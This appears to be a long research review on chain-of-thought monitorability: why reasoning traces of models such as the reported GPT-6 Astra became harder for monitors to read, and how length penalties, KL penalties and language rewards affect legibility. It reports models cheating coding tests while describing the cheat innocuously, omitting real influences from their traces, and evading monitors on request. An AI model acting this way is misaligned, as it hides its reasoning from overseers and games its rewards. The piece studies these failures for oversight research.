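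Even when a model needs its trace to reach the answer, the steps may be wrong. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a model can keep earning rewards while relying on wrong intermediate steps. One of the traces that Yu and colleagues print to illustrate improvement on competition mathematics has a similar flaw. The problem asks for the area of a region that is a square standing on one corner. The model instead describes a triangle with corners that don't belong to the region, but still gets the correct area of 4.5.

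It also doesn't guarantee that people can read the steps. In the task with two chains, a model that wrote a private symbol for each point and could interpret those symbols would earn the same reward as one that wrote the points' names.

A readable trace may leave out something important even when the model needs the trace to answer correctly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult medical cases and kept those in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without a trace. They removed one fact about the patient and measured how often the diagnosis was still right. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, for example, that fact must have influenced at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%, of the right answers. By this calculation, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses,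 but the traces almost never showed this influence. The model may need its trace for tasks such as converting laboratory values, while the patient's sex affects the answer directly through the network.

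## Why did some leading models become harder to monitor in 2026?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's tests suggested that reasoning traces were about as useful to a monitor after reinforcement learning as before it. Nine months later, the company reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Rewarding only the answer may have contributed. But Astra can also solve much harder problems than its predecessors without written reasoning, an ability that seems to come largely from pretraining and the design of the network.

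### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's December 2025 suite contains 13 evaluations, spread over 24 test environments. In each one, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three types:

- In intervention tests, researchers change one thing, for instance by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
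- In process tests, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor tries to predict it.

The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears:

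g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest attempts scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on the suite, reports that the tests can detect simple models that researchers trained to write obscure traces.

Monitors did much better with traces than with actions and answers alone, and longer traces helped them more.

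Pretraining had a clearer effect on monitorability than OpenAI's two large reinforcement learning runs. The company trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, so those tasks can't explain the differences between the models. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI attributes this to larger networks doing more computation for each token, so more of their reasoning can happen internally. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

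### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the same tests and a few new ones. These results come from ordinary conditions, in which nobody encouraged the model to evade its monitor.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
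| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row is because Astra writes shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. It also leaves the trace empty or nearly empty more often. These changes in length can lower the score a great deal even if traces of a given length are as informative as before. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour from long traces, 50% from short ones and none from empty ones. If 80% of a model's traces are long and the rest short, the monitor catches 82%. If the next model's traces are 40% long, 40% short and 20% empty, it catches 56%.

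OpenAI therefore also compared traces of similar length. In three environments, the gap largely closed once the traces were long enough. In these environments, the model gets either a secret side task, coding problems with no honest solution, or health questions with some evidence missing.

In two others, on destructive actions and on health questions with a patient's opinion added, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The added material shifted its answers, but its traces contained what looked like independent reasons for them. The traces were therefore readable but unfaithful, because they left out a real influence. However, Astra's final answers to the health questions acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, which partly explains the higher scores in the second row of the table.

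The wording also changed somewhat. In short traces on the impossible coding problems, Astra often described a cheat as ordinary modularisation (splitting a program into parts), while Sol more openly described bypassing a restriction. OpenAI considers Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, but attributes most of the gap between the two models on these problems to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and innocent behaviour.

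Some of these comparisons rest on very little data. Sol's lower score in one environment, when the monitor saw only actions, was due mainly to two missed cases. Sol was also the monitor, and it may have found traces in its own style easier to interpret. That could exaggerate Astra's decline, but it wouldn't explain the empty traces.

### Solving problems without writing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. It measures how well they reason without writing out their reasoning by making them answer mathematics competition problems immediately. The resulting time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. In the Astra system card, it is 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

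AISI's wider review, published in December, puts Astra at about 40 minutes and earlier models at 6 minutes at most, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The two sets of figures imply a seven- to nine-fold increase. AISI warned in September that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its result. But OpenAI's own tests without a trace also showed a large improvement, including on tasks that require an immediate number, where a model can't move its working into the answer.

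Korbak and colleagues argued that the most serious harms would require long planning, which a transformer has to write down. This was one of the main reasons to expect reasoning traces to be informative, and it weakens as models become able to do longer tasks without writing out their reasoning.

A longer horizon also changes what outcome-only reward favours. Suppose a model with horizon h faces a problem that would take a person T minutes, and its chance of solving it without a trace is

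chance of success = h ÷ (h + T)

The chance is 50% when T equals h, as the definition requires. Suppose too that a written trace always raises the chance to 95%. The advantage of writing out the steps is then the difference between the two:

| Length of problem | No trace, Sol's horizon | No trace, Astra's horizon | Advantage of writing, Sol | Advantage of writing, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 64% | 94% | 31 points | 1 point |
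| 10 minutes | 26% | 76% | 69 points | 19 points |
| 60 minutes | 6% | 34% | 89 points | 61 points |

On two-minute problems, training would almost stop favoring written steps, even though the reward hadn't changed. This is relaxed selection, caused here by the model's new ability. On hour-long problems, training would still strongly favor useful steps.

Relaxed selection doesn't explain why Astra's traces became shorter. If the written reasoning had no effect on success, rewarding only the answer would favour neither longer nor shorter traces, so they could as easily have grown. Something else must have favoured shorter traces, perhaps a limit on reasoning length, which OpenAI listed in 2025 among the ways reinforcement learning could make models harder to monitor.

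### Four influences and two proxies

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (November 2026) reported OpenAI's attempt to separate the causes. They studied four influences on a model, using two proxies for monitorability: how well the model solves tasks without a trace, and how far it can alter its trace on request, which they call controllability.

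| Influence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that makes the model better at predicting text | Improves reasoning without a trace |
| Some changes in architecture | Improve reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training on text that models have written | Can increase control over the trace |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. Their division of the influences matters more to the question of neglect than this forecast does, because the two influences that improve reasoning without a trace have nothing to do with how a developer rewards answers.

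#### Better prediction

The study measures prediction by perplexity, or how much a text surprises the model:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Lower perplexity might go with better reasoning without a written trace, because a model gets better at prediction partly by working out steps that the text leaves out. For example, if a document contains "17 × 24 = 408" with no working, the network has to do the multiplication internally to give "408" a high probability. Pretraining data contains a vast number of such cases, because people leave out most of their reasoning when they write.

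The forum writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence of a strong correlation between how well models predict text after pretraining and how much they can do without written reasoning after fine-tuning. draganover thinks further gains in prediction will reliably make models harder to monitor, and wants every leading laboratory to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has.

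The correlation can't show how much of the effect is due to prediction itself, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, and they usually go through different later training. OpenAI's earlier family of models helps here because its members differed in pretraining but trained on the same reinforcement learning tasks. Among them, too, heavier pretraining was linked to lower monitorability at a given level of ability.

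#### Repeated internal computation

Astra may also be a looped transformer, an unusual architecture that sends information through some of its layers more than once before producing a token. draganover cites a report in *The Information* for this claim. A network with 100 layers that repeated a block of 20 three more times would perform 160 steps in sequence instead of 100. The loop lets information return to earlier layers without passing through the written text, where people could read it.

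OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't account for the increase in Astra's control over its trace. That statement doesn't cover the other proxy, which looping would be more likely to affect. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 warning and at the time a researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to its architecture or to direct pressure on its traces. However, the November study, which Korbak co-wrote, found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a trace. Looping may have contributed only a little to Astra's lower monitorability, but its effect would grow if developers used more of it.

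#### Control over the trace

Reinforcement learning is more likely to have affected the second proxy, a model's control over its trace. To measure control, OpenAI gives a model a problem and an instruction about its trace, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. Long traces are harder to control, so the company compares traces of similar length. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7%, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In AISI's own test, the figures were 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra.

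Astra's control over its reasoning traces increased during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier models had lost control with further training. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that control in those models rose with size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining. Outcome-only reward therefore does not have a fixed effect on control.

OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of Astra's training graded its traces directly, and it is still investigating the cause. It has found that control over what the trace says rose together with the ability to work without a trace. A possible reason is that a model can write whatever it likes in its trace if it doesn't need the trace to reach its answer. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra not to think about the question in its trace. Astra wrote about sunlight on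 a desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the instruction and the question anyway. Recalling a name probably needs no written steps, so Astra could ignore the question in its trace and still answer correctly.

If this explanation is right, the increase in control results partly from the trace losing its function. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have taught Astra to follow instructions more closely in its answers, and the habit may have spread to its traces because the same weights produce both. Neither explanation would make the change a case of decay from neglect.

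Training on model-written text could raise control in another way, because a model that imitates another model's traces may pick up that model's habits, as GPT-5 may have inherited some of its vocabulary from o3. High control isn't limited to Astra or OpenAI. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

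#### Why the proxies are imperfect

Both proxies measure what a model can do. A model that can do without its trace may still use it, just as a person who can multiply two-digit numbers mentally may still write out the working. AISI's findings on control have the same limitation, because they come from tests with explicit instructions and don't show how often models shape their traces in ordinary use. Even when instructed, models still have difficulty maintaining the required style in traces of tens of thousands of words.

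A model that can make itself harder to monitor may not be able to make itself easier to monitor. On the impossible coding problems, Astra's cheating became harder to detect when OpenAI asked it to be harder to monitor, but it apparently could not make itself easier to monitor when asked. The proxies can also miss a real decline. If a model began to use "scoreboard" to mean whatever was grading it, as o3 did, a monitor might misread its traces even though the model was no better at working without them or at changing them on request.

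### Lost function or decayed wording?

A model's written reasoning can become less useful to monitors because the model now does internally the steps it used to write out, or because the wording has become harder to understand. In the first case, the written reasoning should be short or empty, and any sentences that remain should be clear. In the second, it should still contain the necessary steps, but in language that people struggle to follow. Only the second case could be legibility decaying from neglect, and researchers would still have to rule out that training had favored the new wording.

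By this standard, most of Astra's measured decline looks like lost function. The gap narrows among longer traces, as we would expect if the main problem is missing text. Astra is also better at working without a trace, which would explain why some of the text is missing. When researchers told models to evade their monitors, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, mainly on tasks that required little written reasoning.

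There are also signs that the wording has changed. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5, and that more of its phrases have no clear meaning. Its reasoning is still generally understandable, and AISI expects that some of the odd phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context. AISI also has preliminary evidence that traces become less legible in the later stages of long tasks. These observations fit neglect, but pressure for brevity would also make the writing more compressed, while random drift would have no particular tendency to do so.

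Google has published a more direct comparison. Cheng quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward could depend on the trace. Over the run, solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common, while words about cheating in the trace became 61% less common. The share of cheating that the trace never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward could no longer depend on the trace, the amount of wording about cheating stayed roughly constant. Google concluded that the decline was caused by direct pressure on the trace, which in evolutionary terms is selection against candid reasoning.

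In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI tests models shortly before release, after all stages of training have shaped them, so its trends can't show how much each stage contributed.

Outcome-only reward therefore probably explains little of the 2026 decline in monitorability by itself. Pretraining made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, possibly with help from a new architecture, and something in later training favoured shorter written reasoning. Outcome-only reward may have mattered mainly because it doesn't reward a model for writing steps it can manage without. OpenAI could test this by running its 2025 monitorability suite on saved checkpoints from Astra's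 reinforcement learning, holding the length of the written reasoning fixed and using problems the model can't solve without it. If monitorability fell on those problems too, the growth of internal reasoning would not be enough to explain the decline.

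## Does readable reasoning cost a model anything?

Full sentences take more tokens than clipped notes, but this is a disadvantage in training only if something in the set-up makes it one. Training would then select against readable traces, which could make them disappear much faster than if readability merely went unrewarded. The energy used by eyes may have sped up their loss in cavefish in the same way.

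### Who pays for a long trace

Written reasoning costs money, first for the company running the model. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) lists prices for nine leading and near-leading models, from $1.32 to $55 per million output tokens. At those prices, a trace of 10,000 tokens costs between 1 and 55 cents. Long traces also delay the answer and use more memory.

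None of this affects the model's weights until a developer builds it into training. Under a plain outcome-only reward, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a right answer earns the same after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Developers can make length matter in two ways:

- **A length penalty** lowers the reward for longer traces. The reward then depends on the trace as well as the answer, so it is no longer outcome-only.
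- **A token limit** cuts off any attempt that runs too long. The scoring program still checks only the answer, so the reward remains outcome-only, but an attempt that runs out of room before answering earns nothing. Context limits and time limits work the same way.

The 256-token limit in Sullivan and Koller's experiment probably mattered little for complete solutions to school mathematics problems, which tend to be much shorter, but it could have affected attempts that rambled.

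Reasoning traces can also shrink when training doesn't penalize length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about sound came to write almost no reasoning. As with GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces, loss of function alone would not explain this.

### How a small charge decides between two styles

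Suppose a model can solve 17 × 24 with either a clear trace of 20 tokens or a terse one of 10, and its answer is always correct. The developer deducts 0.001 from the reward for each token. The model makes four attempts, two in each style, and the optimiser calculates the advantage with DeepSeek's formula.

| Trace | Reward without charge | Advantage | Reward with charge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
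| 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| 340, 68 → 408 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | +1 |

Without the penalty, training favors neither trace. With it, training pushes against the clear trace as hard as it pushed against wrong answers in the first example, where half the attempts failed. A penalty a thousand times smaller would have the same effect, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Arora and Zanette (2025) found this problem in practice in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. Dividing by the standard deviation made responses shorten so fast that accuracy fell sharply, so they left that step out.

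The effect is much weaker when some attempts fail, because differences in correctness then account for most of the standard deviation. If half the attempts in each style are wrong, the average advantage is only about +0.01 for the terse style and −0.01 for the other. Even this is equivalent to the terse style being right one percentage point more often, which soon outweighs chance in the two-style model.

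Clear writing can still win if it helps the model reach right answers. With a fixed charge per token, training favours the clear style only when

gain in success rate > charge per token × extra tokens

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a small Llama model on school mathematics with a penalty of 0.005 per token, which proved too high. After 50 steps, the average response had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. The additional wrong answers lowered the model's average reward by 0.183, but shorter responses reduced the penalty by 49 × 0.005 = 0.245, so its total reward rose.

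The form of the length penalty also matters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that rewarding the shortest trace drove reasoning to zero. Pulling traces towards a target length shortened them by 60% and lowered the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition by more than 25 points. The final design used a one-sided penalty, which did not pull traces towards a target.

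### What goes first

Much of a long reasoning trace can be cut without making it less clear. One of the models that Arora and Zanette started from wrote more than a page when asked "How much is 1+1?" With a moderate penalty on length, its traces on the MATH-500 problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. In *ExpThink* (2026), the shortest correct solutions that a model had found averaged about 1,000 tokens, while its typical response was still about 6,300. Such a model can cut a lot of repetition before it has to write less clearly. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate pruned traces wrote shorter reasoning that people could still follow and that kept most of the important intermediate results.

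Clark and colleagues tested whether a penalty also changes wording when there is no repetition to remove. They trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most of the sentences had a longer and a shorter correct form, such as with or without an optional "that". They varied the length penalty and the KL penalty, and trained three runs with each combination.

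With neither penalty, the runs used the short form anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. With any length penalty and no KL penalty, every run settled on the short form, leaving out "that" more than 98% of the time. A KL penalty slowed this change but did not prevent it. The experiment separates neglect of a trait from selection against it unusually well, because the runs converged when length was penalized but varied widely when neither penalty applied.

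The habit spread to some phrases the model had not practised, such as "sure (that)". It spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without a KL penalty. Leaving out "that" also does little to hurt readability, and these were short sentences, not reasoning traces. The result shows that a length penalty can select for terser grammar, but not that it makes reasoning unreadable.

The effect of a length penalty also depends on what it counts. In a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but some models learned to reason in Chinese. This may have reduced the penalty because written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter finds very few. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) shortened traces by about 8% by turning common phrases into single tokens, without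 changing the wording. Readable text is therefore penalized more only when it uses more of the units being counted.

### Do shorter traces tell a monitor less?

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of length pressure on three small reasoning models, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. The first was a token limit. The second put a target length in the prompt and lowered the reward for missing it in either direction. The third raised the reward for correct attempts that were shorter than average for that problem and lowered it for correct attempts that were longer.

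They measured faithfulness by asking other models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without its trace on the original question:

faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the trace raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but the size of the cut was a poor guide to the damage:

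| Model | Length pressure | Traces shorter by | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target length | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Comparison with other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Comparison with other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Token limit | 42% | 29.8% | No reduction |
| Olmo3-7B | Token limit | 29% | 38.4% | No reduction |

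Most of the decline came from the models' answers, not their traces. Given patient records, the original Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others. After training with a target length, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal ones. Its traces still described glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, so even a clear trace could not have made them predictable.

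Monitorability declined less. When a user's opinions swayed the answer, a monitor could detect this from the trace almost as well as before, even in traces 70% shorter. The exception was a set of medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a particular answer. At the shortest target length, 512 tokens, monitorability on these questions fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B. The shortened traces either left the cue out or presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached independently.

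The training problems contained no such cues, so the penalty never acted on sentences admitting that a cue had influenced the answer. The models must have carried over a general habit of brevity from mathematics, and this side effect resembles pleiotropy. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that training for shorter traces often had other side effects, including making models more prone to making things up.

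A length penalty can even appear to improve faithfulness. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a forum post on work by Luc Feron and a colleague, describes training Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's penalty. When a hint changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, the trained model was more likely to say it had relied on the hint. The same happened with two other small models. Shorter traces were often more faithful to begin with, but about 59% of the improvement remained after allowing for length, and the researchers could not explain it.

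The result depends on what counts as an admission. According to the post, Arora and Zanette had found a decline in faithfulness by searching for words such as "professor". That method counts a trace as faithful if it mentions the professor's view, even if it then describes the reasoning as independent. Feron and the colleague counted such a trace as unfaithful. They also found that the penalised model took more shortcuts. When asked to count spelling errors in a long text, it sometimes checked whole paragraphs instead of single words, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. In a programming task it left out parts of the code without mentioning this in its trace.

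Comparisons between finished models don't settle the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) found no consistent relationship between trace length and faithfulness. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a median trace of 951 tokens and acknowledged hints 84.9% of the time, while an Olmo model had a median of 3,818 tokens and acknowledged them 56.9% of the time. But a model can acknowledge hints and still write traces that are hard to learn from. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of 12 models and wrote the fourth-shortest traces, yet it ranked second to last on how well weaker models could solve problems using parts of its reasoning.

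### DeepSeek's wasteful shorthand

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. 1a3orn gave the model puzzles about the order of events named after animals, and noticed that its traces grew terser as they went on. The early sentences were mostly complete, while later ones dropped verbs and the spaces after commas. The model also abbreviated the animals' names. This looks like a response to the penalty, but some of the abbreviations made the trace longer:

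| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens. When 1a3orn wrote the abbreviated words out in full and changed nothing else, it took 89.

A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, usually gives a common word its own token and splits an unusual string into pieces. Writing "Dg" therefore saves effort for someone taking notes by hand, but not for a model. The token counts support 1a3orn's view that the model was imitating human notes rather than inventing an efficient code. A penalty for each token may even help preserve ordinary vocabulary, because a common word usually takes only one.

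However, imitation and selection could both have contributed. A penalty might have favoured a note-taking style that the model had learned from people, because dropping verbs and explanations saves tokens overall. The wasteful abbreviations could then have spread along with the useful omissions. Three extra tokens would hardly affect training when whole attempts differ in length by hundreds or thousands. 1a3orn's comparison restored the abbreviated words but not the missing ones, so it doesn't show whether the style as a whole saved tokens.

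A few passages from one finished model also can't show what training changed. The weights stay the same throughout a trace, so a trace that gets terser as it goes doesn't show drift during training. A better test would compare checkpoints from two training runs, one with a length penalty and one without. It would count the tokens in many passages before and after someone rewrote them in full sentences.

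### Does clear writing help its own writer?

A reasoning model reads its own trace as it writes, so writing clearly might help it reach the right answer. *Telegraph English* (2026) describes a compact notation that had to be limited to three symbols in a row, because denser chains became opaque even to GPT-4. If a model loses track of its own shorthand, training that rewards only the answer will select against that shorthand because it leads to wrong answers.

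But a model can read text that people can't. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite documents as dense mixtures of symbols, abbreviations and several languages. By their measure, the rewrites could keep 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the length. University students answered questions much less accurately from the rewrites than from the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

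Compression sometimes lowered accuracy, even when a model read text it had compressed itself. On questions about long documents, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.4% with the originals to 92.5% with its own compressed versions, while DeepSeek's model fell from 94.4% to 78.5% with its own. DeepSeek's model scored 90.2% with GPT-5.4's versions, perhaps because GPT-5.4 tended to compress less. Heavy compression also often made models reason longer before answering, which used up some of the tokens it had saved.

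These models were compressing documents on request, with no training in the new style. A model that practised a private shorthand for thousands of steps might become better at reading it. Models start out much more familiar with ordinary language than with such a shorthand, so clear writing probably has some advantage at first. Nobody has measured how large that advantage is for a model's own reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller's theorem on drift and reward doesn't give its size.

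### Set-ups in which a cost exists

Whether extra tokens reduce a model's reward depends on how the developer trains it:

| Training set-up | When extra tokens reduce the reward | Outcome-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers, with ample room | Only if they lead to more wrong answers | Yes |
| Reward for right answers, with a tight token or time limit | When an attempt would run over the limit | Yes |
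| Target length | When a trace is already at or above the target | No |
| Charge per token | Always, unless they improve accuracy enough to pay for themselves | No |
| Reward for being shorter than other attempts | Nearly always, even if every attempt is short | No |

In the last two set-ups, the pressure continues after the model has stopped repeating itself, so they are the most likely to select against explanations and full sentences. It is greatest on easy problems, particularly if the optimiser divides by the standard deviation, because nearly every attempt is right and the attempts differ mainly in length.

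## Can training hold reasoning close to ordinary language?

Developers have several ways to preserve a model's wording, much as purifying selection preserves a working gene. They can penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, train it to imitate readable text, reward it for staying in one language, or filter the traces that later models learn from. Most of the evidence concerns which language a trace is in, because a program can check that easily. Much less is known about whether words keep their ordinary meanings.

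### Charging a model for change

For text that the model writes, the KL penalty in *DeepSeek-R1* subtracts this amount from the training objective:

β × (r − ln r − 1), where r = reference's probability ÷ model's probability

The penalty is zero when the two probabilities match. Suppose the reference gives an odd word a 1% chance and the trained model gives it 50%. Then r is 0.02 and the bracketed term is about 2.9. At DeepSeek's weight (β = 0.001), the penalty is about 0.003, much smaller than the advantage of +1 that a right answer gets when half the attempts succeed.

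Averaged over the model's own writing, the bracket equals the KL divergence of the model from the reference. Sullivan and Koller's measure of language drift averages over human writing instead, which is why a model that wrote only correct human solutions had infinite drift. If the reference wrote as people do and was right 90% of the time, the penalty's divergence for that model would be only ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.11. For a model that mostly wrote gibberish, it would be very large, because people hardly ever write gibberish. The penalty therefore discourages unreadable text, but only because the reference is unlikely to write it. It penalizes a clear proof just as heavily as nonsense if the reference is equally unlikely to write either.

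Because DeepSeek kept replacing the reference, small changes could also add up. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 26 references in turn. If the log odds of a clear trace fell by 0.1 under each one, they would fall by 2.6 in total, enough to lower the share of clear traces from 99% to 88%.

Many recent training recipes omit the penalty. *LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in several languages, sets its weight to zero and describes this as common practice. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) notes that GSPO, a successor to GRPO, drops it too. This avoids running a second network on every attempt and penalizing long, unfamiliar reasoning that developers want the model to learn. And as Shenfeld and colleagues found, on-policy training can keep a model close to its starting point without a penalty.

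### Readable examples before and between rounds

DeepSeek dealt with R1-Zero's poor readability by alternating imitation with reinforcement learning when it trained R1:

1. The model imitated thousands of examples with a conversational style of reasoning.
2. It went through reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning traces from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and used them all for supervised fine-tuning.
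4. A second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, with rewards based on human preferences in the last 400.

In the third stage, DeepSeek discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the model's output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". The readable examples and the language reward had evidently not been enough to prevent this. R1 ended up much more readable than R1-Zero, but DeepSeek made so many changes at once that it is unclear how much each contributed.

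Qinan Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of imitation in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They chose eight puzzles on which outcome-only training had left both causal importance and sufficiency near zero. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote solutions as if teaching a student. The small model first learned to imitate between 2 and 512 of these solutions, without their final answers, and then received the usual outcome-only training.

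| Traces imitated first | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.18 to 0.28 | About 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Both measures kept rising during the reinforcement learning, although the reward didn't score the trace. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Rewarding right answers probably supported the new steps because they helped, but it would not have supported a readable style that didn't help.

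Imitation has drawbacks when the examples are poor or narrow. DeepSeek left imitation out of R1-Zero's training because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 seems to have become harder to read after the model was fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

### Paying for one language

DeepSeek's language reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

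language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

DeepSeek added a term to the reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. If the target is English, a trace with 180 English words out of 200 earns 0.9 for this term. In 2025 the company reported that the term made traces more readable but slightly lowered performance.

The price can be much higher when a model reasons better in another language. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The model first imitated about 20,000 correct solutions written in those languages. The researchers then compared several rewards:

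| Training | Responses in the question's language | Right answers, in any language |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.0% | 34.8% |
| Imitation only | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, with a small language bonus | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| The same, with a strict language penalty | 99.2% | 31.7% |
| Strict penalty and a bonus for agreeing with its English reasoning | 99.2% | 35.6% |
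| The last method, after a second round | 99.5% | 42.7% |

When training rewarded only the answer, the models stopped reasoning in the languages they had learned by imitation. A small bonus for staying in the question's language didn't prevent this. The reward was 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right language, so staying in that language increased the total reward only if it lowered the success rate by less than 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 percentage points. Judging by the finished models, reasoning in English raised the success rate by about 18 points. A strict penalty gave −1 to any response in the wrong language, even a correct one, so no gain in accuracy could make up for switching.

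In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same small bonus kept 76% of responses in the question's language, but none of its responses to Korean questions. A stronger model may have less to gain from switching to English.

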